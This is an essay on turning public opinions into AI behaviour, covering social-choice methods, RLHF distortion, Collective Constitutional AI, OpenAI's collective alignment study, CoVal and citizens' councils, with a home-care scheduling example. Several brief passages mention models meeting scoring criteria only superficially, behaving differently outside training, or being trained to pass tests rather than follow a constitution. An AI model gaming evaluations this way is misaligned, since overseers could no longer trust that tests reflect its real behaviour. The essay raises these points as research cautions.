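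Klingefjord and colleagues defend their method mainly by arguing that people learn. A vote or an average treats everyone's present opinion as final, but someone who hears a good reason may come to see more in a situation than they did before. Each arrow in the graph also applies only in a particular context, so a value that ranks below others in advice about abortion can still rank first in advice about parenting. These are good reasons to collect judgements about changes in values as well as votes, but they don't establish that a majority can recognise wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues had also not yet trained a model on the graph to see whether people liked the results.

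The researchers say a conflict remained about 4% of the time, and they left these conflicts out of the graph. They suggest handling such cases by voting or by giving people different models.

### Representing several views at once

A council that wants to understand a disagreement can keep several answers instead of combining them into one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to summarise a population's opinions in a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the people. Polis can choose only among statements that participants have written, but this method uses a language model to write new ones, which may suit more people.

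Their method uses two kinds of query. A discriminative query asks how highly a person would rate a given statement. A generative query asks for the statement that would best satisfy a given number of people in a group. With 1,000 residents and a list of five statements, each statement should represent 200 people. The method first looks for the statement that does best when judged by the lowest rating among the 200 residents who rate it highest. It adds this statement to the list, sets those 200 residents aside, and repeats the search with the remaining 800.

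Fish and colleagues prove that the finished list has a property they call balanced justified representation. If 200 or more residents would all rate some other statement "excellent" or better, even one that nobody has written, then at least one of them has already been matched with a statement they rate "excellent" or better. The same holds for every other level of the scale, so no group large enough to deserve a statement and united enough to agree on one is completely ignored.

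The proof assumes that both kinds of query return perfect answers and that the model can read everyone's opinions at once. If the model can read only an eighth of them at a time, then in some cases any method with this guarantee needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the population. Those cases are contrived so that almost every possible set of people has a separate statement that pleases them. If opinions have some structure, random samples are enough, and their size need not grow with the population.

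Fish and colleagues tested how close a real model comes to perfect answers by having GPT-4o predict how 100 Americans would rate statements about abortion, based on their written views and their ratings of other statements. On a scale from 0 to 6, the predictions were off by 0.93 on average. When two real ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

The method then turned the views of these 100 people into five statements. Three favoured abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A fresh sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximise the average rating. Of these 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

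That number is less impressive next to the result of a simpler method, in which GPT-4o read everyone's answers and wrote five statements in one go. With that method, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings. Most of the success therefore seems to come from having a capable model and five statements to match people with. The more elaborate method did represent people better. Under it, the largest group whose members all preferred the same statement from the other method's list to their own had five people, compared with nine under the simple method. A group would need 20 people to violate the guarantee, but the researchers could check only the statements that people had rated.

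Boehmer and colleagues relax the assumption that the model answers perfectly. Their version keeps a guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's mistakes get larger. It also limits the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements. If nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, their version gives the first view nine-tenths of the words. Giving both views the same space would represent everyone but mislead readers about how common each view is.

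### Looking for one statement everyone can accept

A list of five statements could show the council what residents think, but the planner can't build a rota from five rules that contradict one another. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is designed to find a single statement instead. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

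Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule called the Schulze method uses these predicted rankings to pick a winner. The system does this four times. The members then rank the four winning drafts themselves, and the Schulze method picks one. They criticise that statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised version.

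The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views on the questions moved closer together. This shows that a model can draft a group statement at least as well as the study's mediators, which matters because trained facilitators are expensive. However, the preference was modest, and participants dealt with the system rather than each other, so they could reach a shared position without hearing anyone explain why they disagreed.

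Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, criticise the voting step because the Schulze method follows the majority, however narrow. Suppose the model drafts 99 neutral statements that everyone considers interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If slightly more than half the group prefers the insulting statement, it wins. Tessler and colleagues did find that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this was true only on average, which does not protect the minority in any particular group.

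They propose giving every group a veto in proportion to its size, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. A group with 30% of the people can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. A group with 60% of the people needs to agree on only 40% of the alternatives. In general, a group *T* out of *n* people blocks a statement if they all prefer some set of alternatives *S* to it and

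share of *S* > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε,

where ε is a small allowance for error. The statements that no group can block form the proportional veto core. Suppose a model drafts 100 rules for the winter, and the 40% of residents who want shorter visits all rank "the frailest always come first" below 65 of the others. They can block it, even if the other 60% like it best.

A model could write an unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues measure the share of alternatives by how often the model would produce them. Their algorithm draws a batch of statements, picks a person at random, removes the statement that person likes least, and repeats this with other random people until one statement is left. With high probability, this statement is in the core to within ε. The number of statements and answers needed depends on ε and the level of certainty, but not on the size of the population.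 No algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

For an ε of 0.1 and 95% certainty, the formula behind the guarantee still requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many answers. The first person would have to pick the statement they like least from all 10,800. The algorithm can use comparisons between two statements instead, but then it needs many more answers.

In tests it worked with far less data. Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play 100 voters with different backgrounds and write a statement for each. They gave each method only 20 of the voters and 20 statements. The table shows the average ε at which nobody could block the chosen statement about abortion, where lower is better.

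| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| GPT writes a new statement after reading the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| GPT writes a new statement after reading about the 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

With mixed voters, the Schulze method scored 0.0108, while picking the statement that the most voters ranked first scored 0.0865, worse than picking at random. Asking a language model for common ground worked well for a mixed population but badly for conservatives. A town whose residents differ from the general public should therefore be wary of relying on a chatbot for a compromise. All the voters were simulated, so the test shows that the algorithm works as designed, but not that real people would accept its results.

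The veto also depends on who supplies the alternatives. If 90 of the 100 drafts were versions of "the frailest always come first", the residents who oppose that rule could not use their veto, because they would never find enough drafts they preferred. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, as one option, drawing a resident at random and having the model write a statement from that person's point of view.

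### What pooled training loses

Developers of language models already combine conflicting answers on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of replies, and the developer trains one reward model on all their choices. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The usual method assumes that everyone shares a single preference and treats disagreement between people as noise.

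Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can reduce users' satisfaction. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any model could give its users to the average satisfaction the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could end up, on average, half as satisfied as they could have been.

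Combining people's choices mainly loses information about how much they care. Suppose the town trains a model to write to residents about their visits, in either a brisk or a gentle style. Of every 100 residents, 60 value a brisk letter at 1 and a gentle one at 0.8. The other 40 find brisk letters upsetting and value them at 0, and gentle ones at 1. If everyone always chooses the style they like better, brisk letters win 60% of the comparisons, and the model learns to write briskly. Residents then get an average value of 0.6, while gentle letters would give them 0.88, about 1.47 times as much.

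Inconsistent choices can help, because the less reliably people follow their preferences, the more their choices show about how strong those preferences are. In the standard model of such comparisons, a person chooses the brisk letter with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more they value it and β is how reliably their choices follow their preferences. With β = 5, the 60 residents who care only a little choose brisk letters 73% of the time, while the other 40 almost never do. Brisk letters then win only 44% of all comparisons, and the model learns the better style. With β = 20, the 60 choose brisk letters 98% of the time, so brisk letters win 59% of all comparisons and the model learns that style instead.

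Gölz and colleagues prove that standard RLHF can do much worse than in this example, and that its distortion can be unlimited, depending on which pairs of replies people compare. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, is meant to produce a model whose replies people would choose over any rival's at least half the time. Its distortion is the lowest that any method can guarantee, but that minimum also rises with β, because no method can recover information that is missing from the comparisons.

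### Serving different people differently

The town could avoid much of this loss by sending brisk letters to the 60 and gentle letters to the 40, which would raise average satisfaction from 0.88 to 1. To personalise letters this way, the system needs information about each resident and a way to handle new residents it knows nothing about. Asking each resident one question about how they would like the town to write to them may be enough for letters, but not for a value such as respect.

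*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the reflective dialogue system IRDA, argues that modeling each person's values separately lets a developer adapt an agent to each user. When a decision has to be shared, the developer can also see whose values conflict and weigh them openly, whereas pooling feedback hides these trade-offs.

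The studies of the apple-picking agent and the autonomous car also show a limit of personalisation. An agent could reasonably follow its household's idea of respect. But if each car owner chose whom the car should spare in an accident, pedestrians would be subject to choices they had no part in. Even respect is not always a private matter, because an agent that picks apples next to other people's orchards also affects the neighbours.

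Someone therefore has to decide first what people may choose for themselves. OpenAI has asked the public how far assistants such as ChatGPT should adapt to a user's tastes. Boehmer and colleagues report that another trial of Fish and colleagues' method, with hundreds of participants, summarised Americans' views on chatbot personalisation in five statements. Bachmann and colleagues say that people should also decide democratically how much weight each group gets, for example through a council of citizens with expert advisers.

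In home care, the planner can let a resident choose the time of their visits, their carer and the tone of their letters, as long as those choices leave enough for others. It can't give every resident their own rule for who waits, because one person's place in the queue depends on everyone else's. If 60% of residents want the frailest first and 40% want shorter visits for all, the council could apply the first rule in three weeks out of five and the second in the other two. Each group would get its preferred rule in proportion to its size, but a resident who needs the same help every morning might be worse off than under either rule alone.

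## From public answers to changed model behaviour

Suppose most of the town's residents agree that a letter about a postponed visit should give the reason. Someone still has to turn this view into a rule, someone has to approve it, and engineers have to train the model that writes the letters to follow it. At each step, somebody can alter or drop the residents' answer, sometimes for good reasons, and the residents may never find out.

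AI developers follow similar steps when they consult the public. They usually start with a behaviour specification, a written account of how a model should behave. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Both companies have tried to incorporate public answers into these documents.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that they believe this was the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public. The 1,002 participants matched American adults in age, gender, income and geography. They voted on short statements on Polis and could add their own after 30 votes.

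In its own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic is unusually open about the judgement calls it made in getting from these votes to the trained model. The table draws on both that account and the paper.

| Step | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Both organisations | Only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it could take part |
| Examples | Both organisations | Participants first saw 21 ready-made statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution |
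| Moderation | The Collective Intelligence Project alone, using criteria agreed beforehand | 1,127 statements fell to 275 |
| Selection | The research team | The team kept the statements with the most agreement across groups, up to 95 separate ideas |
| Rewording | The research team | The team merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for training |
| Training | Anthropic | Engineers chose the training prompts and how much weight to give harmlessness |

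The screening followed a pilot in which unscreened people submitted off-topic statements. But it probably excluded many people who are affected by AI but rarely talk about it. Moderation removed duplicates, nonsense, and requests that could not be carried out through a constitution, such as asking the AI to report illegal activity.

Polis found two groups of participants, and the team ranked statements by group-informed consensus, the product of the two groups' support. The team stopped at 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained 95, and a similar length made training more likely to work. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. Fewer than half of the 275 statements passed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no single correct threshold. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, less popular ideas would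 also have passed.

Selecting for agreement also removed the statements that divided people. One put the common good above individual rights, another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither passed. The public constitution therefore doesn't settle which comes first. Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict.

Merging the statements changed how much each idea counted. Three statements against racism and discrimination became one principle, so that idea had no more weight than one raised by a single participant. The team wanted to avoid giving an idea more weight just because several people had submitted it independently. Anthropic is not sure this was right, since keeping duplicates might have represented the majority better.

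### Training on the public constitution

Anthropic used Constitutional AI, a method in which a grader model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle. A preference model learns from many such choices, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the preference model rates highly. This resembles RLHF, except that a model applying written principles makes many of the choices people would otherwise make.

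A principle can affect the model only if it is relevant to some of the prompts. If no prompt involves a user with a disability, for example, the grader has little chance to favour the response that suits such a user. Anthropic used the same prompts for the public constitution as for its own, and later said this was probably a mistake.

The engineers' choices could also outweigh the principles. The first models trained under either constitution replied to "hey" by apologising for harmful earlier responses, because the training data contained too much material on harmlessness. Anthropic fixed the problem by giving that material less weight, a setting that participants had not voted on.

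The final comparison used two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, a difference that Anthropic calls clear but small. People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report a barely significant lead of 22 Elo points for the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

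The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. Some responses from the model trained on the public constitution seem to reflect this. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so they do not show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

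None of the tests measured how faithfully either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on designing constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained this way follow particular principles. The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing the constitution changes some behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model behaved as the public wanted.

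### What became of the public constitution

For the Claude 3 models, Anthropic kept its own constitution and added one principle encouraging respect for disability rights, taken from the public project. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* lists Constitutional AI among the methods used to train the models.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains what Claude is and how it should behave (Fortune, 2026). Who writes this document matters because Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should be and behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names several Claude models among its contributors and thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. Experts in law, psychology and philosophy helped, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. The legal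 scholar Kevin Frazier objects that no formal democratic oversight shaped the document.

The new format may also make another public vote harder. People can vote on a list of principles one line at a time. Anthropic now wants Claude to apply broad principles with judgement instead of following rules mechanically, and a long explanation of those principles is harder to vote on this way because accepting or rejecting one sentence can affect the rest.

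### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI asked people to judge particular replies rather than propose rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their choices, and rated criteria for a good response. They had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their own language.

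The participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had a reasoning model, called the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

That 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. The Spec leaves many cases open, and OpenAI had previously trained the model on data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people tend to like. OpenAI could estimate this effect by having the model rank the responses without the Spec. If agreement hardly fell, the 80% would be weak evidence about the Spec itself.

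OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording. The ranker then applied the revised Spec, and OpenAI selected the proposals that brought the ranker's results closer to the participants' rankings. In the human-led version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported each change.

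The researcher noticed things that the automated version missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read a million people's answers this closely. The automated version can handle far more answers, though a different ranker might interpret the Spec differently and recommend different changes.

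OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others, and rejecting others on principle or because they were not feasible. Some of the adopted changes clarified existing wording where the Spec was already meant to do what participants wanted. Other proposals would have changed a principle, and OpenAI was less likely to accept these if the principle ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority.

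Reviewers also considered risks that participants could not see in a single conversation. Someone might reasonably approve of a persuasive political message written for one user without considering what would happen if a campaign sent millions of them, each tailored to its reader. Participants who judged erotic content were not asked to weigh it against children's safety. These are good reasons not to adopt every popular change automatically, and to ask people about the wider effects before concluding what they want.

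### Checking the result with the people consulted

OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the participants, so it may have misread their views. A judgement about one reply can support several rules. Suppose residents prefer a letter that includes a helpline number. The town might conclude that every letter should include one, when the residents wanted it only because the recipient sounded distressed.

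To check, the town could draft the new rule and find cases where it would produce a different letter from the old one. The town would learn nothing from cases where both rules produce the same letter. It could then show residents both letters and ask which they prefer, and whether the new rule matches what they meant. Some cases should also involve a drawback, such as a longer letter that some residents would struggle to read.

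OpenAI could probably have done this, since 685 of the original participants came back to judge new responses in a later study. Huang and colleagues' paper doesn't describe such a check either. The people who compared the finished models came from a separate data-labelling platform, so the participants did not judge the model built from their votes.

A developer would also need to repeat the check after training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the company's models do. Training can lag behind a change in wording, teach something that conflicts with it, or fail to cover unusual situations. A model can also give the right responses in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. To help find such failures, OpenAI has released test scenarios that cover as much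 of the Spec as possible. But they test whether a model follows the Spec, so they would not detect a rule that misrepresents what people asked for.

### CoVal

A ranking shows which reply people preferred, but not why. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used the criteria from OpenAI's study to explain these preferences. For each prompt, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and they could also write and rate their own. After removing unclear and irrelevant entries, the researchers released 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria.

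The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that conflict. One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants on average favoured a clear moral objection, but also favoured a neutral tone that did not scold him.

The reduced version keeps at most four criteria for each prompt. Language models, with human review, rewrite the criteria, merge similar ones, and select those with the highest average ratings that do not conflict. In the manager's case, the final four criteria are that the model should warn him about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders, and not encourage advertising for men only. The moral objection and the neutral tone were dropped, so the reduced version does not show that people had wanted both.

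To score a response with the full version, the researchers add up a contribution from every criterion it meets:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

They divide the total by the highest possible score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight grows slowly, so a criterion with 16 raters counts only twice as much as a criterion with one. The table uses invented ratings to apply the rule to a letter telling a resident that her Sunday visit has moved.

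| What the letter does | Average rating | Raters | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new date | +8 | 16 | +16 |
| Apologises | +5 | 16 | +10 |
| Explains the town's rule | +10 | 1 | +10 |
| Mentions a neighbour's illness | −9 | 16 | −18 |

The best possible letter does the first three things and scores 36. A letter that only gives the date and apologises scores 26/36, or 0.72. If it also mentions the neighbour's illness, its score falls to 8/36, or 0.22.

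The example also shows two weaknesses in the rule. When a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it, so one person's strong opinion can count as much as the milder opinion of 16 people. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion +10 and eight rate it −10, it contributes nothing, just like a criterion nobody cares about.

The score for the reduced version is the share of criteria that a response meets. All five OpenAI models tested scored above 50% on both versions, and the models that reason before answering did better than their chat counterparts. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a way to diagnose differences between models, and warn that a model trained to maximise them might learn to meet criteria only superficially.

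### Why CoVal has two accuracy figures

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Each person ranked three responses to a prompt: the crowd's earlier favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. People preferred the higher-scoring response in slightly over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one ranking per prompt, the scores matched it in about 75% of pairs.

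The second figure is higher because combining the rankings removes much of the disagreement between individuals. Suppose 70% of people prefer the more popular response in every pair, and the score picks that response in 75% of pairs. It then agrees with 70% of people in three-quarters of the pairs and with 30% in the rest:

0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Even a score that always picked the more popular response would agree with only 70% of individual choices in this example. The 75% therefore measures how well CoVal predicts a crowd's choice, and the 60% measures how well it predicts one person's. A developer who wants one default for everyone might care more about the 75%, but one who wants to serve each user well should not treat it as evidence that CoVal predicts individual choices.

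The scores matched the crowd's order less often on the responses from the original study. The full version matched it in 61% of pairs and the reduced version in 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly with the later ones, because the two sets of responses differed. But the later set included responses written to meet the criteria, so the lower figures may better indicate how well the scores work on responses that were not.

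In the later test, the reduced version matched the crowd's order as well as the full version did, at 76%. It could still have lost something important, because the test compares both versions with an average of everyone's rankings, and dropping a minority's criteria need not lower the score. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among their participants. To find out what it leaves out, they would have to measure how well it predicts the choices of people who disagree with the majority.

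### The dispute over authority

OpenAI's announcement starts from the idea that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company describes public input as one way to improve its models' default behaviour, alongside options that let users personalise them. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, but a broad group of staff from different departments gives final approval.

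Critics can reply that the company also chooses the questions. Hitzig and colleagues explain that the prompts covered 12 principles in the Spec that someone could plausibly consider subjective. Participants had no such opportunity to question the other principles, or to say whether OpenAI should release a model at all. OpenAI is more willing to accept public proposals about the Spec's lower-level rules, many of which are defaults that users and developers can already override. The public therefore has most influence over settings that people can often change for themselves. Defaults still matter, because many people may never change them.

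In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the lawyer Nicholas Caputo calls the collective approach to constitutions promising but sees it as a kind of majority rule. The threshold in the 2023 project partly addresses this concern, because a bare majority was not enough to adopt a principle. But, like any Polis score, it protected only the groups that the software had identified. Caputo also compares AI models to judges, who must apply general rules to cases that nobody foresaw. Even if the public approved every word of a constitution, much would still depend on how the model interpreted it.

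Developers have a reasonable case for keeping a veto. A survey of 1,000 people cannot reveal every way to misuse a model, and someone has to be responsible when a popular rule turns out to be dangerous. But this does not justify rejecting proposals privately. A company could publish each proposal, the level of support for it, the decision and the reason. OpenAI has done some of this by releasing its data and describing its review.

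*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, an online essay, proposes a modest commitment for Anthropic. Before any change to the constitution, the company would at least consult Amanda Askell, one of the document's lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model, and would say publicly if it overrode either. This would make disagreements inside the company visible but give the public no part in the decision.

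### Standing councils

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) calls for a permanent public body with real power over AI constitutions. His People's AI Constitution Council would have 100 Americans, randomly selected to represent the country, who would serve for two years. After three months of briefing on AI, they would select three constitutions. AI companies, universities and non-profits could submit candidate constitutions, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures.

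The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would check the candidate constitutions for missing parts and undue risks, and test how models trained on the chosen constitutions behave. It could also call the council back if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Companies would have to train a model on one of the three constitutions to qualify for federal contracts. They could still sell other models elsewhere, though Frazier expects many private customers to prefer the approved standard.

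Frazier argues that existing institutions are poorly suited to this work. Many Americans distrust Congress and would reject its choice of values. Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, but too few took part. Meta later created the Oversight Board, which he thinks is too disconnected from ordinary users. A random draw avoids low turnout by asking a few people to do a lot of work, and the link to contracts gives companies a reason to accept the result.

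The council would still depend on others for its options, because it could select constitutions but not draft them. Companies have far more experience of writing documents that work in training. Anthropic doubts that its team could have trained the models in the 2023 project without close help from the people who invented the method. A citizens' group with 100,000 signatures might therefore submit a good statement of values that nobody had tested. Experts in government and industry would also write the briefing material, so the council would need critics of both to check it.

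Random selection gives every group a fair chance of a seat but doesn't guarantee one. With a purely random draw, a group that makes up 2% of the population would have no member in about 13% of councils. Reserving seats by age, region and ethnicity would help only groups that the organisers thought of. People outside the United States would have no seats, although many of them use the same models.

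Enforcement may be the hardest part. A contract that requires a model to follow a constitution needs a test of whether it does, and the 2023 project had no such test. OpenAI's scenarios are a start, but the company wrote them for its own document. If the government's tests were weak, a company could adopt a council's constitution on paper and change very little, while strict but badly designed tests would lead companies to train their models to pass the tests rather than to follow the constitution. Officials might also use their control over contracts to press for political changes. Frazier tries to limit this risk by keeping the selection out of the government's hands. He describes the proposal as a sketch and accepts that it may have fatal flaws.

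Smaller bodies of this kind already exist. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes one in Snohomish County, Washington, where 29 randomly selected residents met over three weekends in spring 2026. In about 40 hours, they drew up recommendations on how the county administration should use AI. This suggests that ordinary residents can produce such guidance in a reasonable time. But one administration's use of AI is a much narrower subject than how a general-purpose model should behave, and the assembly's recommendations to the County Council are only advisory.

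The town could give a similar panel more power over its winter rule, because the panel could see the results directly. Before the panel met, the council could promise to adopt the panel's rule or publish its reasons for refusing. Then, before the rule took effect, the planner would produce a trial rota and the panel would check whose visits had moved.

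## How far the answers can be trusted

Even if the panel studies its trial rota and approves it, that approval may be unreliable. Some members might have rejected the rota if asked a week later, or if the planner had described visits lost instead of visits kept. Others may have exaggerated how much care they need, or may not know how a missed visit affects someone who cannot reach her tablets. These errors have different causes, and a remedy for one often does not fix another.

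### Answers that change

Test-retest reliability is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. Researchers who collect moral judgements for AI systems usually ask only once, so they cannot measure it. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and of the details about them so that participants would not recognise a repeated case.

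The first study described each patient by four features, including child dependents and past serious crimes. The second used five, including years on the waiting list. The analysis covers the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who answered at least half of the questions.

When a case was repeated, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time if nearly everyone agreed on it. On cases that divided the participants, they gave an answer other than their usual one about 10% to 14% of the time, according to the paper's tables (its abstract gives 10% to 18%). In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to a repeated case at least once.

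These figures understate how often two answers to the same question conflict. If a person departs from her usual answer 14% of the time, two of her answers will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), because they differ whenever exactly one of them is a departure. Her test-retest reliability is then 76%.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found a similar range. It analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer in 6% to 20% of cases, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs.

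People may change an answer because they were careless, found the question hard or changed their minds. Careless people should answer quickly and get easy cases wrong too, but Boerstler and colleagues found little sign of this. In their second study, answers that differed from a person's usual choice on a divisive case took a median of 8 seconds, against 6 for answers that matched it. When participants had to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. But the researchers had already removed every session in which someone failed an attention check, so carelessness may be more common in an ordinary survey.

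The difficulty of the choices fits the results better. The researchers used all of each person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave each feature, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. The closer the two patients' scores were, the less consistent her answers were. This is a problem for systems such as IRDA, which look for the example they are least sure about. Close calls reveal the most about where a person draws the line, but she also answers them least consistently.

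If the widow has changed her mind, her answers should switch once and stay switched. Suppose the planner asks her six times whether she would prefer her usual carer at eleven or a new one at eight. "Eleven, eleven, eleven, eight, eight, eight" suggests a changed mind, while "eleven, eight, eleven, eleven, eight, eleven" suggests a close call. Real answers are harder to interpret. Keswani and colleagues found that about half of their participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers, or they may have been getting tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show which is true of a particular person, and that a system also needs people's reasons.

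The usual remedy is to ask more than once. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's judgements repeatedly over time, so that a system learns lasting views instead of passing ones. If the widow gives her usual answer 86% of the time and her answers vary independently, the majority of three answers matches it 95% of the time. This gain matters because an answer is only worth asking for if it can improve on the planner's own guess. But if she is evenly torn, asking again won't reveal a preference. That hardly matters for her own mornings, because either option will do, but when she is judging who else should get care, the choice still matters to the person who loses.

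### Wording and order

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the certain option. A second group saw the same programmes described by deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by describing the same facts differently. People tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses.

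The town could easily produce the same effect. The council might get different verdicts on the same rota depending on whether it is described as "Forty of the 50 residents will keep their daily visits" or "Ten of the 50 residents will lose their daily visits."

The order of the options can also affect people's answers. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, a preprint from the company Kera Health Platforms, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 1,649 American adults ten dilemmas about how an AI should behave. Each dilemma appeared twice, with the options reversed the second time. On average, people made the same choice both times in 79% of cases.

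Some of the other 21% may be an effect of order, and some may be the wavering that Boerstler and colleagues found. Mitic and colleagues cannot separate the two because they always reversed the options and had no comparison group that saw the same order twice. People took 9 seconds longer on the dilemmas they answered inconsistently, which suggests that many of these were close calls.

The study did not test how wording affects people, who saw only one version of each dilemma, while the AI models saw 21. In one dilemma, a user with little in savings has had a bad day and wants a letter of resignation. Going through the user's finances first counts as "helpfulness" and writing the letter as requested counts as "autonomy", though many people would call writing the letter the helpful thing to do. The researchers report that 19% of people put autonomy first, while none of the 23 models in their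 main comparison did. This shows that people and models differ on these ten stories, but with other stories the same difference might have been labelled something other than autonomy.

Order is the easier problem to fix. If half the residents see each option first, any advantage of being first cancels out in the total, though not in one person's answer. Varying the wording shows how large a framing effect is, but not which answer is right. The average of 72% and 22% is 47%, but there is no reason to think 47% reflects what people really believe. It is better to give both descriptions together: "Forty residents will keep their daily visits and ten will lose them." That removes the most obvious slant, although one fact still has to come first.

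### Hiding, forgetting and exaggerating

People can also report their circumstances wrongly. The widow may hide her trouble with the stairs because she fears being sent to a care home, or she may simply forget. In a 1988 study, Steven Cummings and colleagues followed older people closely for a year and then asked them whether they had fallen. Depending on the period they were asked about, 13% to 32% of those with a confirmed fall did not recall one. Regular check-ins can record a fall before the person forgets it, but they help much less if she wants to hide it.

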